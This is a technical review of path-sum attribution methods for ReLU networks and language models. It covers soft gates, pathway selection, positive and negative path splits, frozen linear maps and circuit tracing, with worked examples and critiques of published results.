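In the small network, soft gates almost remove the jump in the gradient of y at x2 = 0.5. Between (2, 0.49) and (2, 0.51), the map changes only from (1.99, −0.04) to (1.99, 0.07). At (2, 1), well away from any border, the map is (1.95, 1.86), close to the true gradient, which is (2, 2).

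The argument assumes that nearby changes to the input affect each gate independently, which is doubtful for units whose input patches overlap. It also uses one τ for all ReLUs, although some pre-activations vary much more than others. *Playing the Network Backward* uses a similar soft gate but estimates the spread of each unit's pre-activation by passing the mean and variance of noisy inputs through the network.

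Soft gates will probably not reproduce the image as guided backpropagation does. In the random three-layer network, v keeps its sign and still averages to zero, so the attribution map remains noise.

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested their backward rules on 1,000 ImageNet images with three networks. In two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and a VGG network, they softened the ReLU and max-pooling gates. The third network, PVT, is a transformer whose gates are already smooth, so they softened nothing there. Instead, the backward pass treats PVT's gates, normalisation statistics and attention weights (which set how much each part of the image draws on the others) as constants, whereas the true gradient also includes the effect of changes in them. They used these rules in four existing methods, namely the gradient, SmoothGrad, FusionGrad (which adds noise to the weights as well as the input) and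 an ascent method. The ascent method moves the image a step in the direction of its map, recomputes the map and repeats this five times, and the total change to the image serves as the attribution. Five measures compare the original and modified versions of each method:

- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in the score that the map predicts and the actual change, when noise replaces patches of the image.
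- Focus is the share of the attribution that falls on the target class in a mosaic of several photographs.
- Faithfulness correlation shows whether patches with larger attributions lower the score more when grey replaces them.
- Monotonicity correlation shows whether pixels with larger attributions change the score more when noise replaces them.
- Max sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map under slight noise.

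The table gives the averages for ResNet50. Lower is better for infidelity and max sensitivity.

| Method | Infidelity | Focus | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity correlation | Max sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.241 | 0.275 | 0.952 |
| Gradient, soft gates | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.389 | 0.420 | 0.119 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.331 | 0.364 | 0.639 |
| SmoothGrad, soft gates | 8.1 | 0.713 | 0.326 | 0.352 | 0.220 |
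| Ascent | 29.5 | 0.584 | 0.278 | 0.231 | 1.267 |
| Ascent, soft gates | 5.4 | 0.726 | 0.382 | 0.421 | 0.244 |

Across all networks and methods, the modified version was better in 46 of 60 comparisons, worse in seven and inconclusive in seven. It was better in 33 of the 40 comparisons on the convolutional networks, which are the only ones that test soft gates, and in 13 of the 20 on PVT. The modified rules lowered the infidelity of the ascent method by a factor of 5.5 on ResNet50, 3.3 on VGG and, without any softening, 2.8 on PVT. Infidelity and focus improved in all 24 of their comparisons and max sensitivity in 11 of 12, but the two correlations improved in only 11 of 24.

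### Do better scores mean a truer map?

The gradient is the network's exact slope at the input, so a map that differs from it must be better at something else. Infidelity measures how well a map predicts the effect of large changes to the input. These changes usually move the input into other linear regions, so a blend of several regions' slopes can predict their effect better than the exact slope of one region.

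The small network shows a possible drawback of this. Starting from (2, 0.49), suppose we raise or lower either x1 or x2 by 0.5. Changing x1 moves the output up or down by 1. Changing x2 in either direction raises the output by about 1, because g1 opens on one side. If we rescale each map to fit these four changes as well as possible, as Satkiewicz and colleagues do, the infidelity is 0.72 for the gradient and 0.48 for the soft gates. The soft map has lower infidelity because it gives x2 a value near zero, which is the best-fitting slope for a V-shaped response. But changes of this size in x2 affect the output about as much as changes in x1, and the soft map gives the wrong slope at (2, 0.49).

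Max sensitivity is flawed because a map that never changes gets a perfect score. Focus is stricter than most localisation scores because its mosaics include other classes, but it still measures only where the attribution falls.

A sixth measure, left out of the 60 comparisons, tests whether maps depend on the class by correlating the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. On ResNet50, the average correlation for the ascent method rose from 0.002 to 0.212 with soft gates. It also rose on VGG, and on PVT under the rules without softening. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because classes share visual features, which is plausible. But guided backpropagation also produced clear pictures that barely depended on the class, and none of the six measures involves randomising the weights, so the tests don't rule out the same problem here.

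With "ostrich" as the target class, the ascent maps added ostrich-like necks, eyes and beaks to photographs that contained no ostrich. The maps are useful for finding out what would make the network respond more strongly to a class, but they don't show what the network responded to in the original photograph.

The scores don't establish that networks organise an important part of their computation along paths whose gates are well above zero, although Satkiewicz and colleagues take their results as a strong sign that they do. At (2, 1), the soft gate of h3 is about 0.05, so the soft map includes the two paths through h3, which contribute nothing to the output of 4. Including them may make the map better at predicting the effect of moving the input far enough for those paths to matter, but the network did not use them to compute this output.

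## Can individual paths or groups of paths serve as explanations?

The derivative with respect to an input is the sum of the weights of its active paths. It can be near zero because all the paths are weak or because strong ones cancel. The individual path weights would distinguish these cases, but there are too many to read, since even the small digit network described earlier has about 210 billion paths to each output. Researchers have instead reported groups of paths, formed by selecting units or by sorting the paths by sign.

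### Paths as sets of units

In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) define a path as a connected set of hidden units and call it activated if every unit in it is positive. A one-way path has at most one unit per layer, while a multi-way path can have several. A path with units in every hidden layer has its own linear model, Wx + b. W sums the weights of all input paths that run only through units in the set, and b does the same for paths that start at first-layer biases. The attribution map multiplies W by the input. If the set contains every active unit, the map is gradient × input.

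The small network has three activated one-way paths of this kind at (2, 1):

| Units | Weights for x1 and x2 | Contributions of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1, g1 | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| h2, g1 | −2, 2 | −4, 2 |
| h2, g2 | 2, −2 | 4, −2 |

These contributions and the −2 from the bias path add up to the output of 4. The contributions of the two features differ from row to row, so the explanation depends heavily on which rows we keep.

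Lim and colleagues select the units for a given class with an algorithm that works backward from the output:

1. In the last hidden layer, multiply each unit's value by its weight to every class score.
2. For each unit, apply a softmax to these products to get a share for each class.
3. Keep the units whose share for the chosen class exceeds 1 divided by the number of classes, up to a maximum number called the width.
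4. Move down one layer and repeat, counting only connections through the units already kept.

The selection stops after a chosen number of layers, called the depth. Below that, the method uses the ordinary gradient with all active units.

The motivating example for the method is a network with two first-layer units, u1 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and u2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4). These feed v = ReLU(u1 − u2 + 2), and the output is y = v − 1. An input belongs to the positive class if y is above 0. At (x1, x2) = (1, 4), the values are u1 = 3, u2 = 1, v = 4 and y = 3.

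The path through u1 has the linear model x2 − x1, and the path through u2 has 4 − x1 − x2. The biases of v and y together add 1 to each, so the scores at (1, 4) are 4 and 0. The second score is exactly on the boundary between the classes, but Lim and colleagues describe it as negative and conclude that the two paths predict different classes. Their conclusion does hold at the nearby point (1, 4.5), where the scores are 4.5 and −0.5.

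The algorithm assigns u1 an importance of 0.953 and u2 an importance of 0.269. With two classes, the threshold is 0.5, so the algorithm keeps only u1. The resulting explanation is x2 − x1, in which x2 supports the positive class.

Lim and colleagues consider this more consistent than an explanation that mixes both paths. But near (1, 4) the output is 5 − 2·x1, which doesn't depend on x2 because the weights of x2 on the two paths cancel. The explanation is consistent only because it leaves out the path with the opposite weight on x2. It does correctly answer the narrower question of what would happen if we removed u2, in which case the output would be x2 − x1 + 1.

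Lim and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on ten ImageNet classes. They started from different units in the last hidden layer and got one map that highlighted a fox's eyes and another that highlighted its ear. In a photograph of two huskies, separate paths picked out the two dogs. The network mistook a photograph of a mantis for a prison, and the "prison" map highlighted a background that resembled bars. These cases show a use for groups of paths, since a single gradient map would merge the parts.

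They also measured how the prediction changes as the highest-ranked pixels are added (insertion, where higher is better) or removed (deletion, where lower is better).

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.883 | 0.215 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.928 | 0.438 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.924 | 0.168 |
| Pathwise explanation | 0.936 | 0.179 |

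Selecting units improved both scores over gradient × input, which is the most informative comparison because it uses all the active units. The advantage over the other methods is slight on insertion, and two of them did better on deletion. The results also vary with the width and depth. For example, when the path covered only the top layers, a larger width made the maps worse by admitting less important units.

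### Critical pathways and pruning

Another way to choose units is to find the smallest group that reproduces the network's output for a given input. Earlier work removed about 87% of the units in VGG-16 without changing the prediction and treated the rest as the critical pathway. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, show that such a group may have played no part in the original computation, because removing an active unit changes the pre-activations in the next layer and can open a gate that was closed.

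This happens in the small network at (2, 0.49), where g1 is closed and the whole output of 3.02 comes through h2 and g2. If we remove h2, g2 drops to 0, g1 opens, and the output becomes 2.98. The units h1 and g1 now reproduce the output almost exactly, although neither contributed to it before. The gradient through them is (2, 2), whereas the original gradient is (2, −2).

To show how far this can go, Khakzar and colleagues designed a pruning algorithm to find irrelevant pathways. It repeatedly removes the active unit with the least influence, but never a closed one. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the units were left. About 69% of the remaining units had been closed for the original image. The earlier method, which learns a strength for each unit's gate, selected far fewer originally closed units when all strengths started at 1, but they still made up about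 8% of its selection.

Khakzar and colleagues instead rank units by their contribution to the output. One version uses the absolute value of a unit's activation times its derivative, and another uses integrated gradients, with the unit's value rising from zero. Both give a closed unit a contribution of zero. They then freeze every unselected unit at its current value, which keeps all the gates unchanged, and take the gradient through the remaining units. They call this the "pathway gradient".

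At (2, 0.49), this method selects h2 and g2 and returns the correct gradient, (2, −2). At (1, 2), it selects h1 and g1, the two units with the largest contributions, and returns (2, 2) instead of (1, 3). The difference comes from the frozen units h3 and g2, which contribute less but still affect the slope. Selection discards far more paths than units. A pathway that keeps a tenth of the units in each of four layers contains only one in 10,000 of the possible paths through them.

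They prove that the frozen network is linear in some neighbourhood of the input. This is a limited advantage, because the full network has the same property at almost every input and the proof gives no minimum size for the neighbourhood.

The experimental evidence is stronger. The researchers generated images that maximised the output of a network restricted to 2% of its units. For a photograph of figs, the units selected by contribution produced recognisable figs, while most pruning methods produced something like noise. The pathway gradient also changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. In another test, they removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network, so lower accuracy indicated a better ranking. On CIFAR-10, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.574 for the integrated-gradients version of the pathway gradient, 0.584 for Grad-CAM and 0.741 for ordinary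 integrated gradients.

The maps show that contribution is a better guide than pruning for selecting pathways. Khakzar and colleagues also take the quality of the maps as confirmation that the selected pathways are the critical ones. But Grad-CAM did almost as well without selecting a pathway, so a good map doesn't establish that the network relied on the units in the selected pathway.

### Separating positive and negative paths

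Sorting the active paths by sign leaves none out. *Playing the Network Backward* proves that a path's sign depends on how many negative weights it contains. For a positive input value, a path with an even number of negative weights raises the output, and a path with an odd number lowers it. The path x2–h2–g1, for example, has two negative weights and raises the output, so ignoring every negative weight would lose some of the supporting evidence.

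We can compute both totals without listing the paths. Each unit keeps a positive total p and a negative total n, the summed sizes of the positive and negative active path weights from that unit to the output. Moving backward across a positive weight multiplies both totals by it. A negative weight multiplies them by its size and swaps them. In the small network at (2, 1), this gives:

| Unit or input | Positive total p | Negative total n | Derivative p − n |
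|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| g2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| h2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| h3 (closed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The derivatives of h2 and h3 are both zero, but the totals show that h2 has strong opposing effects while h3 is off. Calculating the totals takes about twice as much computation as ordinary backpropagation.

### Splitting a network into two monotone parts

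Zimmermann and Loho separate positive and negative evidence in the forward pass as well. They represent each value a as a difference a⁺ − a⁻ and each weight matrix as W⁺ − W⁻, where both parts have only non-negative entries. A layer then computes

z⁺ = W⁺a⁺ + W⁻a⁻

z⁻ = W⁻a⁺ + W⁺a⁻,

with the positive and negative parts of the bias added to z⁺ and z⁻. The difference z⁺ − z⁻ is the original pre-activation. Since ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, the two parts of the unit's output are

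a⁺ = max(z⁺, z⁻) and a⁻ = z⁻.

Repeating this through all the layers gives f = g − h. If the whole input starts in the positive part, both g and h are monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers them. They are also convex, because sums with non-negative weights and maxima of convex functions are convex.

In the small network at (2, 1), the split works out as follows:

| Unit | z⁺ | z⁻ | a⁺ | a⁻ |
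|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| h2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| g1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| g2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| y | 14 | 10 | – | – |

The output is 14 − 10 = 4, whereas sorting the active paths by sign gave 12 − 8. Both parts are larger here because h3 adds 2 to each, even though it is closed. The gradients of the two parts are (5, 4) and (3, 2), compared with (4, 4) and (2, 2) for the active paths. Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives the correct gradient, (2, 2), in both cases. Zimmermann and Loho see it as an advantage that their split preserves information about closed units, but this also means the positive part includes terms that contributed nothing to the network's actual output.

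In a deep network, both parts become very large because nothing cancels within either. Zimmermann and Loho therefore rescale the values and subtract a multiple α of the summed path sizes from the gradients. Setting α = 0 leaves the gradients of the pure split, and α = 0.5 gives multiples of the original gradient. For example, x1 has totals of 4 and 2, and subtracting half their sum from 4 leaves 1, which is half the derivative. Their backward pass also uses the original network's gates instead of the maxima in the split.

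They tested several split-based methods on 566 photographs with exact object outlines, after choosing layers and settings on 50 others. The main method, SplitCAM, is modelled on LayerCAM but multiplies a hidden layer's values by the adjusted gradients instead of the original ones. The table compares the best split-based method with the best competitor on each measure. Higher scores are better on all measures.

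| Network and measure | Best split method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, highest point falls on the object | 0.938 | 0.887 (guided backpropagation) |
| VGG16, share of attribution on the object | 0.651 | 0.632 (guided backpropagation) |
| VGG16, drop in score as top pixels are removed | 2.404 | 2.474 (LayerCAM) |
| ResNet18, highest point falls on the object | 0.972 | 0.971 (LayerCAM) |
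| ResNet18, share of attribution on the object | 0.673 | 0.664 (LayerCAM) |
| ResNet18, drop in score as top pixels are removed | 1.395 | 1.757 (guided backpropagation) |

The split clearly helped locate objects on VGG16 but made almost no difference on ResNet18. Zimmermann and Loho claim state-of-the-art results on both networks for faithfulness, localisation and robustness. But on ResNet18, Grad-CAM's maps were more stable under small changes to the image, with a maximum change of 0.131 compared with 0.219 for the most stable split method. The strongest competitor for locating objects on VGG16 was guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the class.

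The pure split can also perform badly. SplitGrad averages the adjusted gradients over a layer's channels. The highest point of its map fell on the object for 95.6% of the images at α = 0.35 and 89.8% at α = 0.5. With the pure split (α = 0), the figure was only 40.1%, below the 45.8% for a random map. The best explanations therefore came from a compromise between the split and the ordinary gradient, and that compromise no longer corresponds to a simple sum over paths.

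### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* describes path totals with a game between two players, one who wants a high output and one who wants a low one. Play starts at the output and moves backward through the network. At each unit, the player whose turn it is can stop or continue. If the player continues, play follows a random incoming connection, chosen with probability proportional to the size of its weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. The input values and biases determine the payoffs, and a player's best strategy is to continue exactly when the unit's gate is open.

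The size of a path's weight equals the probability that play follows the path, multiplied by the total size of the incoming weights at each unit along it. In the small network, play follows the path from y through g1 and h1 to x2 with probability 2/3 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/6. The incoming weights at y, g1 and h1 have total sizes of 3, 2 and 2. Multiplying 1/6 by these totals gives 2, the path weight. Grouping these products by whose turn it is when play reaches the input, then summing each group, gives the positive and negative totals, and their difference is the gradient.

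The paper also uses a game to describe the αβ rule, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that treats positive and negative terms separately:

R(i) = Σj [α · (w(j, i)·a(i))⁺ / Z⁺(j) − β · (w(j, i)·a(i))⁻ / Z⁻(j)] · R(j).

Here (t)⁺ is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise, and (t)⁻ is |t| if t is negative and 0 otherwise. Z⁺(j) and Z⁻(j) are the sums of the positive and negative terms in unit j's pre-activation, including the bias. The constants satisfy α − β = 1, and common choices are α = 2 with β = 1 and α = 1 with β = 0.

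In the small network at (2, 1), the pre-activation of g1 is the sum of 3 from h1, −1 from h2 and −1 from the bias. Suppose g1 has a relevance of 2.

| Rule | To h1 | To h2 | To the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The shares add up to 2 in every row. With α = 2, this holds only if the unit has terms of both signs. A unit like g2, which has only positive terms, would pass on twice the relevance it received.

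The αβ rule also corresponds to a probability distribution over paths. At each open unit, a coin toss chooses between the positive and negative terms, and play moves to one of the terms with the chosen sign, with probability proportional to its size. From g1, play moves to h1 with probability 1/2 and to h2 or the bias with probability 1/4 each. *Playing the Network Backward* proves that if positive moves are weighted by 2α and negative ones by 2β, the difference between the two players' totals gives exactly the αβ attributions once they are scaled by the output.

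### Comparing path distributions

The distribution over paths contains more information than the map, which records only where the paths end. *Playing the Network Backward* compares two distributions P and Q with the Hellinger distance,

H = √(1 − Σ √(P(path)·Q(path))),

where the sum runs over all paths. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. Because the overlap factorises layer by layer, one backward pass computes it exactly without listing the paths.

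The paper applies this distance to the layer-by-layer randomisation test for heatmaps. The distance rose sharply when the first layer was randomised, then levelled off near its value for a fully random network. Some heatmaps changed much less. Basic LRP maps for the trained and fully randomised VGG-16 networks still had a rank correlation of 0.341, and the αβ maps of an image transformer had a correlation of 0.454. For individual images, the similarity of the maps was almost unrelated to the distance between the path distributions.

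The problem with such maps is that much of the change in the paths disappears when we add up their contributions at each pixel. The paper notes that such a map remains inadequate for debugging, regardless of how the paths change.

The distance is also hard to interpret. It measures how often play follows each path and ignores the factors that weight the paths in an attribution. On VGG-16, the distance for the αβ game was 1 even between two photographs of the same class, so it could not distinguish a change of weights from an ordinary change of image. The gradient game was more informative there, with an average distance of 0.513 within a class and 0.607 between classes. On ResNet-50, only the αβ game separated the classes.

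### The same function can have different paths

A function doesn't determine the paths of the network that computes it. Consider two networks that both output x1 for every input:

A = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1)

B = ½·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ½·ReLU(−x1 − x2) + ½·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ½·ReLU(x2 − x1).

Network B adds half of x1 + x2 to half of x1 − x2, so x2 cancels. At (3, 1), its two open units contribute 2 and 1 to the output of 3. The table gives the attributions of x1 and x2 in each network.

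| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Only the unit with the largest contribution | (3, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| αβ rule with α = 1, β = 0 | (3, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) |

The last two methods give x2 a positive attribution in network B, although changing x2 never affects the output. The totals of positive and negative path weights for x2 also differ between the networks, since both are 0 in A and ½ in B. We can make these totals as large as we like without changing the function by adding c·ReLU(x2) and subtracting it through a separate unit.

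Representing the paths involves further choices. *Playing the Network Backward* gives each branch of a skip connection probability 1/2 in its game. Other probabilities, with matching correction factors, would give the same gradient but a different distribution over paths. Reordering the units in a layer leaves the network's function unchanged, but the Hellinger distance would treat the reordered paths as different.

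One can defend path explanations as descriptions of how a particular network computes its output, since A and B compute x1 differently. On this view, it is correct to report that B uses x1 + x2. But it is a mistake to conclude from this internal step that x2 influences the output. To draw conclusions about the inputs, we have to add up all the active paths, including those through x1 − x2, and that sum is the gradient.

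## Does the closed form extend to transformers and language models?

Most language models are transformers, which are not piecewise linear. For any input, we can still write each step of a transformer as a matrix times the step's input, and multiplying the matrices out gives a sum over paths. However, the product is no longer the gradient.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer updates the list at every position in two steps. An attention block moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer, processes each position separately. Skip connections add each block's output to the existing list. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

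Three kinds of operation break piecewise linearity: smooth gates, normalisation and attention.

| Operation | Output | Factor that depends on the input |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU, also called Swish | z·σ(z) | σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution |
| RMSNorm | x/r(x) | 1/r(x), where r(x) is the root mean square of the entries of x |
| Attention at position q | Σₛ α(q, s)·V·x(s) | α(q, s), the weight on position s |

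SiLU and GELU replace ReLU, and their gates take values between 0 and 1. RMSNorm keeps the activations at a steady scale. In attention, each position computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from every position it can read. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the "values" V·x(s).

In every row, the output is an input-dependent factor times a linear function of the input. If we freeze these factors at their current values, each step becomes a constant matrix, and the output is again a path sum. A path's weight now includes an attention weight for each attention step, a gate for each MLP unit and a factor of 1/r for each normalisation.

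### Why the frozen map differs from the gradient

A SiLU unit with z = 1 has a gate of σ(1) ≈ 0.731 and an output of 0.731. With the gate frozen, its slope is 0.731, and slope times input reproduces the output exactly. The true derivative also includes the change in the gate:

σ(z) + z·σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)) = 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928.

Gradient × input therefore attributes 0.928 to z, more than the whole output. The two slopes can also have opposite signs. At z = −2, the frozen slope is 0.119 but the derivative is −0.091.

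Satkiewicz and colleagues point out that the frozen map equals the gradient for ReLU and max pooling, where the extra term is zero, but generally not for SiLU, GELU, normalisation or attention.

Normalisation shows how much the frozen map's gradient can differ from the true one. For x = (3, 4), the root mean square r is about 3.54 and the first normalised value is 0.85. The frozen map holds r fixed, so this value depends only on the first entry, with a slope of 0.28. When r can vary, raising the second entry raises r and so lowers the first normalised value, at a rate of 0.14. Scaling both entries by the same positive factor leaves the value unchanged, so the true gradient × input sums to zero even though the value is 0.85.

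The frozen map divides the current output among the inputs, while the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in them. In a ReLU network without biases, the two are the same matrix.

### Frozen maps of real language models

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed the frozen map for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The method needs no retraining. It instructs the software to treat the gates, normalisation factors and attention weights as constants when it computes derivatives. This produces one matrix J(i) for each input token, and the model's final embedding is

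y = Σᵢ J(i)·x(i).

The sum has no bias paths because the linear layers in these models have no biases. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. A revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary gradient times the input was not close to the true output.

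These tiny errors confirm that the implementation is correct. They are not evidence that the matrices explain the model, because other choices of what to freeze would reproduce the output equally well. For example, Llama 3 uses SwiGLU units, which compute SiLU(g)·u from two weighted sums, g and u. Golden freezes SiLU(g) and keeps u linear. We could instead freeze σ(g) and u and keep g linear. If g = 1 and u = 3, the output is 2.19 either way, but the first choice attributes all of it to the inputs of u and the second to the inputs of g.

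Golden split each matrix into directions ordered by strength. On 100 short phrases, a single direction dominated the first token's matrix. The matrix's average "stable rank", a measure of how many directions matter, was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest directions in later layers corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "only", while those in early layers were unintelligible. Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. But each matrix comes from the frozen map for one prompt and changes with every prompt, so the model as a whole may use many more directions.

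In a pilot test, Golden took a matrix from the prompt "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into the processing of other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden regards this as validation that the matrices capture meaning, but reports only one example for each of three models.

The frozen map is also exact only at the given input, whereas the effective weights of a ReLU network hold throughout a linear region. A short distance away, the frozen map can be very different. Golden argues that this matters little because real inputs consist of discrete tokens, so no one needs to know what happens between them. But replacing even one token is a large change to the input, and the frozen map cannot be relied on to predict its effect.

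### Circuit tracing as a path sum

Golden's matrices give each token's total contribution, but not the intermediate steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for those steps in an 18-layer research model and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual MLP units often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called features, are rarely active, and many respond to a recognisable concept.

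A feature reads the list x at its layer and computes

a = JumpReLU(w·x).

JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise, so its gate is again 0 or 1. Each feature contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Training reduces the error in these predictions and penalises feature activity. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

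To explain the output for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model":

1. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder.
2. They add the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction as a constant error term.
3. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the resulting local replacement model reproduces every output exactly, but only for that prompt, because its error terms are specific to the prompt. The feature gates are the only remaining nonlinearities, so the model is piecewise linear. Unlike a ReLU network's output, its output can jump at a border, because a feature switches on at its threshold instead of at zero.

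The contribution of feature s to the pre-activation of feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s)·w(s→t),

where w(s→t) sums over every route between them through skip connections and attention heads. Each route's weight includes the frozen attention weights along it. The contributions flowing into a feature add up to its pre-activation. Together they form an "attribution graph" that connects the tokens, active features and error terms to the output.

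For example, the 18-layer model, Haiku's smaller counterpart, completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths ran from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to a "say DAG" feature.

To measure a node's influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues sum over paths of every length. They place the contributions in a matrix A with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself combines pairs of steps, so A² covers two-step paths, A³ covers three-step paths, and

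B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

covers them all. The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops. With the signed weights w in place of A, this series would give the ordinary sums of path weights. Ameisen and colleagues instead take absolute values and rescale the contributions into each node to add up to 1, so B measures shares of influence without their signs.

In the small network at (2, 1), g1 receives 3 from h1, −1 from h2 and −1 from its bias. Their absolute values give shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The output receives 2 from each of g1 and g2, so each has share 1/2. All of g2's input comes from h2. The influence of h1 on the output is 1/2 · 3/5 = 0.3, and that of h2 is 1/2 · 1/5 + 1/2 · 1 = 0.6. Continuing to the inputs gives 0.6 for x1, 0.3 for x2 and 0.1 for the bias. The score for h2 is high even though its effects on the output through g1 and g2 cancel.

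### How faithful is the replacement?

The local replacement model matches the original exactly because its error terms correct for any difference. Without error terms, and with attention running normally, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the test left out the easiest cases. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features.

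The "replacement score" is the share of influence that reaches the output from the tokens without passing through an error term. If the bias in the small network were an error term, the score would be 0.9. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, the score was 0.61, compared with 0.37 when each transcoder covered only one layer. Ameisen and colleagues call a second score "completeness", but it is unrelated to the completeness of attributions. It measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from sources other than error terms, and was 0.80 and 0.78 for the same two graphs.

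The method fails on some prompts. When Haiku refused a scrambled-text request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

A graph with few error terms can still describe the wrong mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in the original model and observed the effects. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first. When they perturbed the original and local replacement models in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

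These tests provide stronger evidence for short chains of features than for long ones. They also kept attention fixed in both models, so they couldn't detect effects that work by changing where the model attends.

### Replacement models in 2026

Researchers have since applied circuit tracing to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] and finds that the model produces qualitatively the same images even without error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes the total number of active features and divides them among layers as needed. Over 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by only 0.04 and the completeness score by only 0.008 compared with fixing the number per layer.

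In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question whether the replacement units are necessary. They examined 13 public transcoders and found many features that each closely matched a single unit of the original MLP. In late layers, these features often accounted for about half of all feature activity. The other features varied between training runs, and their derivatives did not match those of the MLP.

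They also built a replacement model from the most active original units and added a trained linear correction. It matched the original model's next-token predictions more closely than the transcoder versions did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues had found original units worse on both measures, but they had not used such a correction.

Transcoders did represent narrow concepts better than the original units. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the original units almost never did. The transcoder computes similar outputs to the original network through different paths, so its features can be easy to interpret without corresponding to steps in the original computation.

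### Why did the model attend there?

The main objection to frozen attention is that it doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. Suppose a position attends to two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are 10 and 0, the output is 8.8, and the frozen map attributes all of it to the first token. But removing the second token would raise the output to 10, and raising its score to 2 would reduce the output to 5.

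Fixed ReLU gates have the same limitation, because the path sum doesn't show what keeps a path open. Attribution graphs also omit inactive features, even when it is crucial that another feature switched them off. In Haiku, for instance, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features.

Ameisen and colleagues raise the attention objection themselves and give examples where freezing the attention weights makes their graphs "essentially useless". In one, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. In another, Haiku picks the correct date in a multiple-choice question, and the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the list of options. They defend freezing the weights as a way to divide the problem in two, first explaining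 the output given the weights and then explaining the weights.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, take up the second part. Before the softmax, the attention score between positions q and k has the form

score = x(q)ᵀ·M·x(k),

where M combines the query and key weights. They write each x as a sum of features plus a bias and an error, then multiply out. Each term in the score then belongs to a pair of components, one at each position.

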